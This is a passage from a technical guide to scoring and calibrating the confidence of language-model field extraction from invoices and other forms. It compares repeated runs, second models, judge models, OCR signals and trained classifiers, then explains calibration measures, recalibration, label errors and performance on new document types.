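More runs don't help catch errors that the model makes every time. If the scan reads 1580.00 instead of 1530.00, all five runs will probably return 1580.00. A badly worded field description can also lead the model to return the delivery date instead of the invoice date in every run.

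Repeating the extraction also produces false alarms on free text, because an exact comparison counts differences in phrasing or layout as disagreement. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, to extract 116 fields from public health studies at the UK Health Security Agency. They extracted each field ten times with the model's randomness set almost to zero. On average, the most common answer appeared in 7.1 of the ten runs. Agreement averaged 0.94 for the type of study but only 0.55 for the outcomes it measured. Some of the variation was in the facts, and some was only in phrasing or layout.

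The fields with low agreement were mostly the ones the model got wrong. Reviewers found 90% of the study designs acceptable but only 50% of the outcomes. A designer can therefore use repeated runs to find which *kinds* of field need work, and running the model ten times on a few dozen documents costs little enough for that. A confidence score also has to separate right from wrong values within one kind of field, and the study did not test whether agreement does this.

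### Comparing two models

Replacing the extra runs with a different company's model should reduce repeated errors. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the same instructions and had each extract 48 fields from eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. The job cost $3.22. A surgical resident graded every answer against a human-prepared reference.

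| Grades for the two models | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 315 |
| Both partly correct | 28 |
| Both incorrect | 15 |
| Different grades | 26 |
| Total | 384 |

GPT-5.2 gave 56 answers that were not fully correct. In 43 of those cases, Gemini's answer received the same grade. Comparing the two models' answers would expose some of the 43, because two incorrect answers can differ. But the paper counts pairs of partly correct answers as agreements, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed these, which make up half of GPT-5.2's faulty answers.

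The grading was strict, so an answer that gave an average but left out the range was only partly correct. Most of the faults were small omissions like this. Two models would likely make the same omissions, since both had the same instructions and could stop at the same obvious number.

Vivekanantha and colleagues emphasise that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but their table adds up to 339 (88%). Either figure matters less for review than it seems, because when the models give different answers, a person still has to decide between them.

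Simsa and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running two or more models and sending a field to a person if the models disagree or if the stated confidence falls below a limit such as 0.85. This is a sensible way to catch more errors, but they did not test it.

### Having a model check the form

A *judge* is a model that receives the document and the completed form and rates the answers. It may be the same model that filled in the form, but its task is different because it can compare a given value with the text instead of having to find one. It can also describe any errors.

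A model checks a field poorly when the question it is given is poorly designed. In *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues showed a small open model a résumé and a job title and asked whether the title was correct, allowing only "True" or "False". The model caught 13–14% of the wrong titles and accepted the rest. In a simulated batch where 5% of the titles were wrong, it was still right 91% of the time, because most titles were correct. A stronger model would surely do better, but a checker that a supplier calls "91% accurate" may still miss most of the errors.

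A judge can check the fields one at a time or all at once. Suppose a document is 5,000 tokens long and the form has 20 fields. To check each field separately, the judge reads 100,000 tokens, plus the instructions, while one check of the whole form reads 5,000. Goh and Mueller found that separate checks detected errors better. They think a judge that rates everything in one pass spreads its attention badly across the fields. However, one company told them that it hit its provider's usage limits when it ran separate checks on forms with more than 50 fields.

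Their own method, CONSTRUCT, is a compromise that always uses five checks, however many fields the form has. Each has different instructions, and all five run at the same time:

- One argues why the form might be wrong and then scores the whole form from 0 to 100.
- One scores each field from 0 to 100 and may not go above 50 if it cannot verify the value.
- One rates each field in words, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect", which the program converts to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.
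- One lists the fields that seem wrong and then scores the whole form.
- One weighs the evidence for each field, lists the doubtful ones and then scores the whole form.

Each of the two lists also gives every field a number, 0.1 if the field is on the list and 0.9 if it isn't. The field's final score is the average of its four numbers. Suppose a wrong invoice total gets 0.2 from the numerical check and "Likely Incorrect", which counts as 0, from the verbal one, and appears on both lists. Its score is (0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.10. If a field appears on only one list and gets 1 from both the numerical and verbal checks, its score is (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, so a threshold of 0.80 would flag it because of that one list.

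When all the checks return, the scores can only range from 0.05 to 0.95, and every correct field shown in the paper's appendix scores exactly 0.95. This clustering helps separate suspicious fields from the rest, but, much as with repeated sampling, the scores barely distinguish the approved fields from one another. The 0.99 and 0.03 on the Brightstone invoice fall outside the possible range, so they probably come from different settings or from a run in which some checks timed out.

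CONSTRUCT also scores the whole form, partly with a *harmonic mean*. To get one, divide the number of fields by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores:

*harmonic mean* = *n* ÷ (1/*S*₁ + 1/*S*₂ + … + 1/*S*ₙ)

Suppose 19 fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05. The reciprocals of the 19 high scores add up to 20, and the reciprocal of the low one is also 20, so the harmonic mean of all 20 scores is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50. The ordinary average is 0.905, which makes the form look fine. The harmonic mean suits a whole form because one wrong field makes the form wrong. CONSTRUCT calculates it separately for the numerical and verbal checks, then averages the two results with the three whole-form scores from the other checks. Reviewers can use this final number to decide which forms to open first, but it doesn't affect the scores of individual fields.

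Goh and Mueller used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, to check forms filled in by five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On all four of their test sets, CONSTRUCT ranked fields better than either a single judge that scored all the fields at once or separate judges for each field. They present these results only as charts. Removing any one of the five checks lowered the overall AUROC by 3.2–5.7%, while adding more checks raised it by less than 1%.

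These results deserve some caution. Cleanlab sells this kind of scoring, and Goh and Mueller also built the test sets. More importantly, the rival judges were given a general-purpose prompt to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", although creativity is irrelevant to a field like an invoice date. CONSTRUCT prompts the model to look for errors and be strict, so some of its advantage may come from better wording rather than from using five checks. A team could easily test this by giving a single judge the strict instructions.

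CONSTRUCT scores only the top-level fields of a form. In the insurance test set, "policy details" is one field containing the policy number, the holder's name, the type of cover and the dates. If that field gets a low score, the reviewer is sent all of these values, although the written explanation that comes with the score may show which one is in doubt. Designers who want a score for each value need to make each value its own top-level field.

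A judge can catch impossible dates, values that contradict the text, and plausible values that the extractor made up. But it reads the same text as the extractor, so any scanning error affects both. Judges are also weak at noticing omissions, though asking about each blank field separately helps.

### Reading the document in two ways

Kumar gets another kind of score by comparing the results of his two prompts. One, which he calls the Hunter, asks for a named field, and the other, the Mapper, asks for a list of what the document contains. They tend to fail in opposite ways, so comparing them should reveal more than running either one twice.

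If both return the same value, it is more likely to be correct. If they return different values, the document probably contains several candidates. A value that only the Hunter found may be made up. If neither found anything, the blank is somewhat more likely to be correct, but both could have missed an answer in small print.

ExtractConf also compares where the two readings found the value. In each reading, the model reports the words near its answer, and a program finds those words on the page and measures the distance between the two places. For example, if an invoice shows US$1,530.00 as both the subtotal and the total, two readings can agree on the amount but take it from different lines. Because the model reports the nearby words itself, they are evidence of where the value could have come from, not a record of how the model found it.

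A classifier using only the agreement between the two values had an AUROC of 0.828. Adding the second reading to a classifier that already had all the other signals raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928, a gain within the margin of error. The AUROC alone doesn't establish Kumar's view that adding the second reading is the most valuable step in building the scorer.

The number of model calls is also unclear. Kumar says the method needs two calls per document regardless of the number of fields, but also describes the Hunter as extracting each field independently. If the Hunter needs a separate call for each field, a 20-field form requires 21 calls instead of two. Anyone copying the design would need to know which version gives the reported accuracy before setting a budget.

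### Evidence from the page

The methods so far all depend on what a language model writes. For scanned documents, confidence scores can also come from the *optical character recognition* (OCR) software that turned the image into text. This software usually returns a confidence figure for each word it reads. A program can find the extracted value in the OCR text and look up the figures for its words. It can also measure how sharp the image is where the value appears.

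OCR confidence costs almost nothing if the organisation already uses OCR, and it detects the misread digits that every other method misses. Extend now recommends replacing its token-probability score with OCR confidence and a separate checking model.

In Kumar's test, a classifier using only OCR signals had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.880 for the one using token probabilities. This is weak support for his view that the documents cause the errors, because a gap of 0.016 is too small to be meaningful with 267 fields. Also, by the definitions in his appendix, the two most influential signals in his full scorer measure how closely the text around the answer matches the extracted value. They are closer to the quotation check from the previous section than to a measure of legibility. A wrong value may fail to match the page because the scan was blurred, but also because the model made it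 up.

OCR confidence doesn't show when the model has put a correctly read value in the wrong field or made a wrong inference. For example, a clearly printed delivery date gets a high score even if the model puts it in the invoice date field. Documents that were never on paper, such as emails and most electronic invoices, may have no OCR scores.

### Training a classifier on past mistakes

None of these signals catches every error, so an organisation can combine them. It collects labelled fields, records all the signals for each one, and trains a small program to predict whether the value is correct. ExtractConf does this with 40 signals and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

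The classifier can learn how the signals interact. For example, a disagreement between two readings about where a value appears may matter little on a clean page but suggest an error on a blurred one. Kumar found that the classifier using only location signals was the weakest of those he built.

| Score tested on 267 invoice fields | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
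| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier: location on the page | 0.814 |
| Classifier: agreement between two readings | 0.828 |
| Classifier: token probabilities in detail | 0.880 |
| Classifier: OCR signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier: everything except the second reading | 0.911 |
| Classifier: everything (ExtractConf) | 0.928 |

The biggest jump in the table is between methods that use no labelled fields and methods that do. The score for token probabilities rises from 0.705 to 0.880 when a classifier trained on detailed statistics replaces a fixed average. A team with a thousand labelled fields may gain more by training on the signals it already has than by adding another.

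Kumar then applied the trained scorer to 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.858. This is a fall from 0.928, but still well above what the simple methods managed on the invoices, and it suggests that the scorer had learned something more general than the quirks of one kind of form. (The scores themselves still needed adjusting before anyone could read them as probabilities.)

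Kumar's best-known result cannot be right as he states it. He reports that if the process accepted 80% of the invoice fields, 99.1% of the accepted values would be correct. But only 73.3% of all the values were correct, so even with a perfect scorer, accuracy at 80% coverage could be no higher than 73.3 ÷ 80, or 91.6%. The paper's abstract gives the 99.1% for "the top confidence band", which may be a much smaller group. The AUROC doesn't depend on this claim, but the 80% figure is not a reliable basis for planning staffing.

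The test also covers only one extraction model, GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper came out. Fourteen of the 40 signals depend on the token probabilities that GPT-4o returns, and Kumar did not test the scorer without those signals. The result for OCR signals alone suggests that the scorer would still work on scans, but a team using a newer model would have to rebuild and retest it.

In *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) trained a small language model to read a description of a photograph and the camera details that a larger model had extracted from that description. The small model returns a separate probability for each of six fields, such as the lens and the shutter speed. The program uses these probabilities to choose among the answers of six extraction models, or to leave a field blank. Its answers scored 0.890 on a scale that penalises both wrong and missing values, compared with 0.745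 for the best single model. When Kotte hid the original description from the scorer, the result fell to 0.695. A scorer given only the completed form can estimate whether a value is typical, but not whether it came from the document.

PromptPort learned from 248,964 labelled examples, more than 200 times as many as ExtractConf. It had to learn from raw text what a correct answer looks like, whereas ExtractConf started from measurements chosen in advance. Most organisations don't have a quarter of a million labelled forms, so ExtractConf's approach is more practical for them.

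MacDonald and colleagues used the checking model's internal state instead of its answers. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. MacDonald and colleagues trained a classifier on these lists for the last three tokens of the question about the job title. In the simulated batch with 5% errors, the classifier caught 98.8% of the wrong titles and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the right ones. The same model's "True" or "False" answers had caught only 13% of the wrong titles.

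This striking difference suggests that a model can hold information about an error that its answer doesn't reveal. But the test was easy, because the wrong titles were either blank or absent from the résumé, and an ordinary text search would have found most of them. Real errors are more often titles from the wrong job. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which means running an open model rather than using a commercial interface.

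Any trained classifier can become less reliable under distribution shift. Changing the extraction model can have the same effect, because the new model may make mistakes that look different from those in the classifier's training examples.

### Choosing a method

Many organisations will use the confidence score that comes with an extraction product. They should find out how the product calculates it, since a score of 0.95 might describe the legibility of the scan, the model's choice of words or a judge's opinion. LlamaIndex's *Metadata Extensions*, the documentation for one such product, warns that a score of 0.8 does not always mean an 80% chance of being correct and that the meaning varies by version. It tells customers to recheck their threshold whenever they change versions or document types.

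How the product combines the scores also matters. Extend's documentation gives an example rule that processes a form automatically if its average score is at least 0.98. A form with 19 fields at 1.00 and one at 0.60 averages exactly 0.98, so the rule would process it automatically despite the low-scoring field. Extend also provides the lowest score on the form and scores for individual fields, and either is a better basis for review.

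When the text is clean and electronic and the team has no labelled fields, a strict judge is the best starting point after the rule checks from the previous section. For scans, OCR signals should come first because they take little work to get and because a judge can't recover a digit that is missing from its input. A team can combine several signals by hand, for instance by flagging a field if any one of them is low, but each extra signal adds false alarms. Once the team has about a thousand labelled fields, a classifier can learn how much weight to give each signal.

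| Method | Extra cost | Errors it finds | Errors it misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few characters per field | Answers the model found ambiguous | Confident mistakes | As one signal among several |
| Token probabilities | Almost none, if the interface returns them | Hesitation between two values | Misread scans; it also flags harmless choices of wording | Short values in a fixed format |
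| Repeated runs | One full extraction per run | Unstable guesses | Mistakes the model repeats | Finding weak fields during design |
| Two models | A second full extraction | Mistakes only one model makes | Omissions and misreadings that both share | Small batches where errors are expensive |
| One judge for the whole form | One more reading of the document | Contradictions with the text | Fields it skims; misread scans | Long forms and a small budget |
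| One judge per field | One reading for each field | Contradictions, more reliably | Misread scans | Short forms, or a few critical fields |
| Five varied checks (CONSTRUCT) | Five readings | Contradictions and inventions | Misread scans; errors inside nested fields stay unlocated | Clean text and no labelled fields |
| Two differently built readings | At least one more reading | Invented values and competing candidates | Mistakes common to both readings | Forms with many optional fields |
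| OCR and image signals | Almost none, if OCR is already in use | Misread characters; values that are not on the page | Real values in the wrong field; wrong inferences | Scans, faxes and photographs |
| Trained classifier | Labelled fields, plus the cost of its signals | Combinations that no single signal reveals | Mistakes unlike those in its examples | Large, steady volumes of similar documents |

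## Testing and calibrating the scores

To find out what a confidence score of 0.95 means, an organisation has to compare the scores with correct answers on its own forms. A short formula can correct scores that are too high or too low, but if the scores do a poor job of ranking fields by how likely they are to be correct, the organisation needs a better scorer.

### The test, step by step

1. Draw whole forms at random from the documents that arrive in normal work, over a period long enough to include bad faxes and rare suppliers.
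2. Have people find the correct value of every field, including the blank ones, without seeing the model's answers.
3. Divide the forms into two sets, one for adjusting the scores and one for testing them.
4. Run the extraction and the scoring on both sets with the same model, instructions and schema as in production.
5. In the first set, sort the fields by score, cut the list into groups, and compare each group's average score with the share of its fields that are right.
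6. Work out an adjustment from the first set, apply it to the second, and repeat the comparison there.

The reviewers' corrections can't serve as labels for testing the high scores, because reviewers see only the flagged fields.

All the fields from one form have to go into the same set. The fields of an invoice share a scan, a layout and a supplier, so if they are split between the two sets, the second set partly repeats the first and the scores look better than they are. Kumar kept each document's fields together for this reason when he tuned his scorer. An organisation that expects new suppliers should also keep each supplier's invoices together, so that the test includes suppliers that weren't used to adjust the scores. Because fields from the same form share these features, 2,000 fields from 100 forms usually contain less information than 2,000 fields from 2,000 forms.

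### Two measures of calibration

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyₖ − average scoreₖ|

Here *N* is the number of fields and *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*.

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each field's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one:

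Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (scoreᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose ten fields, six of them right, fall into three groups:

| Group | Scores of right values | Scores of wrong values | Average score | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Middle | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| High | 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

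The ECE is (0.3 × 0.22) + (0.3 × 0.13) + (0.4 × 0.21) = 0.189. All three groups score higher than they should.

The ten squared differences add up to 2.186, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.219. The wrong value that scored 0.92 contributes 0.846 of that total, because squaring makes confident mistakes count most.

The Brier score combines calibration with how well the scores separate right from wrong. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration. A lower Brier score also does not always mean the scores are more useful. In the first section's examples, the ten fields that all scored 0.60 have a Brier score of 0.24, while the ten in perfect order have a worse Brier score of 0.35, even though their scores only need adjusting.

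ECE depends on how the analyst groups the scores. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that most of models' stated scores fall on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions, the ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value when the number of groups rose from ten to twenty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids nearly empty groups by sorting the answers and putting an equal number in each group, with 11 groups for 1,000 answers. Fields with identical scores should stay in one group, even if this makes the groups slightly unequal.

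Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. If ten fields each have a 90% chance of being right, often eight or ten will be right instead of nine, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), one model's ECE averaged 0.263 in samples of 50 answers and 0.240 in samples of 500. Individual samples typically differed from their average by about 0.04 for samples of 50 and 0.008 for samples of 500. The 0.008 is somewhat too low, because all the samples came from the same 771 answers and the samples of 500 must have overlapped heavily. Still, a supplier's ECE from 50 fields is little use for comparing two products.

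### Correcting the numbers

*Isotonic regression* replaces each score with the accuracy of nearby fields, under one rule: a higher score may never get a lower result. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the labelled fields from the lowest score to the highest, and write 1 beside each right value and 0 beside each wrong one.
2. Wherever a number is higher than the one after it, replace both with their average. If that average is lower than the number before it, include that number in the average too.
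3. Repeat until the numbers never fall.

In the ten-field example, the right value scored 0.60 comes just before the wrong one scored 0.75, so both scores become 0.50. The right values scored 0.80 and 0.85 come before the wrong one scored 0.92, so all three scores become 0.67. The sequence now rises from 0 to 0.50, 0.67 and 1, so the procedure stops. A new field gets the result for the range that contains its score.

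*Logistic recalibration* fits a smooth curve instead. It first converts each score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), which are 0 for a score of 0.50 and 1.39 for 0.80. It then multiplies them by one number and adds another:

*L* = *a* × ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) + *b*

The adjusted score is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᴸ). A standard program finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the labelled outcomes most probable. For the ten fields, *a* is about 0.98 and *b* about −1.16. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the program must first move it slightly, for example from 1 to 0.999.

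| Original score | Value | After isotonic regression | After logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Wrong | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | Right | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | Right | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.85 | Right | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.92 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.96 | Right | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.98 | Right | 1 | 0.93 |
| 0.98 | Right | 1 | 0.93 |

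Isotonic regression has given the top three fields a score of 1 because three out of three were right, which is far too little evidence for certainty. The scikit-learn source code contains a warning against using the method with far fewer than 1,000 labelled examples. Logistic recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it works better with a few hundred examples, but it can't fit an irregularly shaped relationship.

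As long as *a* is positive, logistic recalibration keeps the fields in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties but never puts a lower-scoring field above a higher-scoring one. A wrong value that scored above most of the right ones therefore won't drop below them, which is why recalibration left the AUROC of Kumar's scorer almost unchanged.

Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough to recalibrate his scorer for a new kind of document, but he appears to have miscounted. He split 828 fields from shop receipts into five parts. The usual form of this procedure fits each adjustment to four of the parts, or about 660 fields, and tests it on the remaining 165 or so.

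### The same score on different fields

Both methods use only the score, so a date and a job description that each score 0.95 get the same adjusted score. Suppose 99% of the dates with that score are right but only 91% of the descriptions. With equal numbers of each, the overall accuracy is 95%, which matches the score, so the ECE doesn't reveal the difference.

Averages of this kind can hide large differences. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models extract 22 details from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. Before comparing the answers, they sorted the details by how much interpretation each needed. When all four models gave the same answer, it exactly matched the reference 85.8% of the time, but the rate was 96.6% for the details that needed the least interpretation, 73.2% for the middle group and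 38.1% for those that needed the most.

Only 21 of the 910 unanimous answers concerned the hardest details, so the last figure is imprecise (its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 59%). The middle group matters more in practice because it contains 98 of the 129 mismatches. If a process accepted every unanimous answer, most of the errors it let through would be in that group, which the overall 85.8% does not show.

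Kumar found a similar pattern in his invoice scores. The scores for numbers were well calibrated, but free text with high scores was wrong more often than the scores implied, even though his classifier took the type of field into account.

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate adjustment for each type of field, combining similar types where labels are scarce. Separate adjustments can also improve the ranking across the whole form. If dates and descriptions both score 0.95, and the adjustments raise the dates to 0.99 and lower the descriptions to 0.91, the descriptions go to a reviewer first.

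Groups other than field types matter too. *Multicalibration* means calibration within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. For example, the date on a faxed invoice from a new supplier belongs to the groups for dates, faxes and new suppliers. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to language models answering questions. Their scores could be too high for questions about academic citations and too low for questions about state capitals, yet correct on average.

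Checking calibration by group requires someone to choose the groups first, and the obvious choices may be wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trained a program to find groups of questions on which a model was consistently overconfident or underconfident. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worst group had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and on average that group contained 41% of the questions. Isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often made it worse for questions on which the model was already well calibrated.

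Those tests used multiple-choice questions and judgements of which answer people preferred, so the figures may not apply to forms. A team can still look for such groups by hand, by listing the labelled fields that scored above 0.95 but were wrong and checking whether they share a supplier, language or page layout.

### Why high scores need the most labels

Nobody will check the accepted fields, so the test has to be most precise where the scores are highest. But errors are rare there. In the invented batch from the first section, 160 of the 17,000 accepted fields are wrong. A random sample of 200 accepted fields would contain about two errors on average, and about 15% of such samples would contain none. A sample of 1,000 would contain about nine. With so few errors to count, a team needs an upper bound on the true error rate as well as an estimate.

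The usual ten groups of equal width are too coarse at the top of the scale, because all scores from 0.90 to 1 fall into one group. A team considering a threshold of 0.97 needs to know the accuracy on both sides of it. The team can use narrower groups at the top, such as 0.90–0.95, 0.95–0.98 and 0.98–1, and label more fields from them.

Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring fields distorts the overall accuracy, ECE and Brier score unless the team weights each labelled field by the number of fields it represents. If the team labels one in 10 of the high-scoring fields and one in 50 of the others, each labelled high-scoring field has a weight of 10 and any other labelled field has a weight of 50.

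### When the labels are wrong

The labels often come from records that people filled in during ordinary work, and some of those records are wrong. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many were wrong in a study at a hospital in Tübingen. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracted up to 61 details per patient from German notes on prostate cancer treatment. For the ten patients in the test set, a medical physicist checked the existing entries against the notes and made the final decisions. About 7.5% of the entries needed correction, most often the date of diagnosis or the date of a score for how well the patient copes with daily life. Ten patients at one hospital can't establish a general rate, but the result is a good reason to check any archive before using its entries as labels.

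Errors in the labels make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose the model is right in 96% of fields, the labels are wrong in 7.5%, and a wrong label never matches a wrong answer from the model. The model's answer will match the label in 0.96 × 0.925 = 88.8% of fields, so the measured error rate will be 11.2% instead of 4%.

Mistakes in the labels distort the measured error rate most among the accepted fields. If 1% of these fields are really wrong, the test will show 8.4%, and most of the apparent errors will be correct fields with wrong labels. Recalibration will then lower even the best scores to about 0.92, and a threshold of 0.95 would accept no fields.

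Wrong labels also make a scorer's ranking look worse than it is. If, as before, 96% of the values are right and the test labels 7.5% of those as wrong, nearly two thirds of the fields labeled wrong are really right. A perfect scorer, which ranks every right value above every wrong one, would score these fields as high as other right fields, so its measured AUROC would be about 0.68 instead of 1.

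Labels can also make a model look better than it is, especially when people create them by correcting the model's output. If they catch 80% of its mistakes, they label the rest as correct, and a true error rate of 4% appears as 3.2%. The people who label the test forms should therefore not see the model's answers.

A practical way to clean the labels is to review every field where the label and the model disagree. Someone who did not do the labelling sees the document and the two values, in random order and without being told which came from the model, and decides whether one, both or neither is right. If both are defensible, the field needs a clearer definition. In a test of 1,000 fields with the error rates above, there would be about 112 disagreements to review. The same person should also check a random sample of the agreements, because the labeller and the model can make the same mistake,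 such as reading 03/04/2024 on a European invoice as March 4 instead of April 3.

The model can be wrong where the record is empty. Nachbar and colleagues developed their instructions using notes from patients whose records lacked 24 dates for the daily-life score. The physicians' notes contained the date in 23 of those cases, but the model answered correctly in only 14.

Sanlier and colleagues took more care over their reference answers. Two people independently checked each answer against the original article, and a third settled the remaining differences. But the researchers did not record how often the first two disagreed. That rate would have given a rough idea of how many errors could remain.

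They also found that many mismatches differed only in wording. Three reviewers applied a written rule, fixed in advance, that allowed abbreviations and synonyms but no change of meaning. This reduced the number of unanimous answers counted as mismatches from 129 to 43 and raised the accuracy of unanimous answers from 85.8% to 95.3%. A team has to settle such rules before calibration, or the scores will partly predict how answers are worded.

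### What happens on a new kind of form

*VERDICT*, by Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues at the technology company Quantiphi (2026), provides the most detailed evidence on how distribution shift affects the scores. Their system gives each field two scores, one for the value and one for its location on the page.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash fills in the form. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, then receives the page image and the finished form, and draws a box where it finds each value. Meanwhile, the system records four kinds of signal: the probabilities of the tokens that describe the box, the model's internal numbers, what the image shows inside the box, and whether OCR software finds the value there. A small neural network turns these signals into the two scores. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 40% of the area the two cover together.

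Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the network on 75,469 fields, mostly from business documents, and tested it on 15,291 fields from other documents of the same kinds. They then tried it on two new kinds of form, notices of large shareholdings (6,229 fields) and filings by agents of foreign organisations (501 fields). These are the results for the value score:

| | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Foreign-agent filings |
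|---|---|---|---|
| Values right before any review | 60.0% | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
| ECE | 0.031 | 0.193 | 0.354 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.90 | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Accepted values that were right | 94.5% | 81.9% | 97.7% |

The scores were much less reliable on both new forms than on the familiar documents, even though the extraction was more accurate. An organisation that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

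The scores failed in different ways on the two forms. On the shareholding notices, reviewers would have read two thirds of the fields, but 18.1% of the accepted values were still wrong, only slightly below the 22.8% for all values. This failure lets errors into the accounts. On the foreign-agent filings, the accepted values were very accurate, but most of the right values scored far too low. Roughly three quarters of the fields that scored below 0.50 were right, so this failure mainly wastes reviewers' time.

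Replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, which made more mistakes, produced the same pattern. The AUROC was 0.956 on familiar documents but 0.692 and 0.753 on the new forms. The change of document caused the drop whichever model did the extraction.

Some signals held up better than others when the type of document changed. On familiar documents, the small model's internal numbers were the most informative. A simple classifier trained on one set of those numbers from familiar documents had an AUROC of 0.493 for the location on the shareholding notices, which is no better than guessing. When Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the same classifier on the notices, it reached 0.911, so the numbers still contained the information, but in a different pattern. The OCR check barely depended on its classifier's training data, with an AUROC of 0.797 for one training set and 0.799 for the other.

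For a new form without labels, the paper therefore recommends judging locations by token probabilities and the OCR check, but not the internal numbers. A much simpler system, which searched the OCR text for the value without using the small model, also worked well on the shareholding notices. At a threshold of 0.50, it accepted 87% of the values, and 84.6% of those were right. The full system accepted 74%, of which 81.7% were right.

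### What about 120 labels can repair

Harikrishnan and colleagues then continued training the network on a few labelled fields from each new form and tested it on other documents of that form:

| New form | Labelled fields | AUROC for the location | AUROC for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholding notices | 117 | 0.641 → 0.905 | 0.605 → 0.799 |
| Foreign-agent filings | 124 | 0.675 → 0.829 | 0.841 → 0.745 |

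The paper's abstract covers only the location results. The value score matters more for deciding what to accept, and the labels made it worse on one of the two forms. On the foreign-agent filings, its AUROC was 0.841 without labels and still just 0.769 with 358 labelled fields. On the shareholding notices, it kept improving and reached 0.908 with 584 labelled fields.

A likely reason is that the scorer had too few mistakes to learn from. At the usual error rate, 124 fields from the foreign-agent filings contain about 17 wrong values. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because at most 143 fields from these filings were left for testing. A team that retrains a scorer should compare the old and new versions on forms that neither has seen, and keep the old one if it ranks fields better.

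Adjusting the scores is less risky than retraining, but it corrects less of the problem. Harikrishnan and colleagues also tried *temperature scaling*, which is logistic recalibration with *b* fixed at zero. With 100 labelled fields, it lowered the ECE in all eight tests on new forms, by between 0.004 and 0.159. The ECE was still 0.069 to 0.354 afterwards, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 on familiar documents, and the ranking stayed as poor as before.

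They add that coverage at a fixed threshold does not change either, but that is true only for a threshold of 0.50, because temperature scaling moves every other score between 0 and 1. If the scaling halves the log-odds, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and falls below a threshold of 0.90. A team that adjusts its scores therefore has to set its threshold again.

The value score ranked fields less well when the form had another field of the same kind, such as a second date or a third name. The AUROC for these fields was 0.050 to 0.133 lower across all six combinations of document type and model version, so it makes sense to give them their own group in the calibration test.

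### Excellent scores for a system that accepts nothing

In the VERDICT paper, the least useful system produced the best-looking result. Before Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the small model to draw boxes, it put only 1.9% of them in the right place on the shareholding notices, yet its location scores had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006. After training, it put 58.6% in the right place, but the AUROC fell to 0.636 and the ECE rose to 0.210.

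The untrained model's figures are correct. When almost every box is wrong, a scorer that gives almost every box a score near zero is well calibrated, and the few correct boxes are easy to pick out. But at a threshold of 0.50, the process would accept about 1% of the untrained model's locations, and only 64% of those would be right. With the trained model, it would accept 77%, and 68% of those would be right. Harikrishnan and colleagues point out that good calibration figures can be misleading in this way, so they report coverage beside accuracy.

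*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high, uniformly high scores can produce a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE). Such scores give no way to choose which fields to review. A supplier that reports a low ECE should therefore also state the coverage and accepted-field error rate at its recommended threshold, and the number of wrong values in the test.

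## Setting the review threshold

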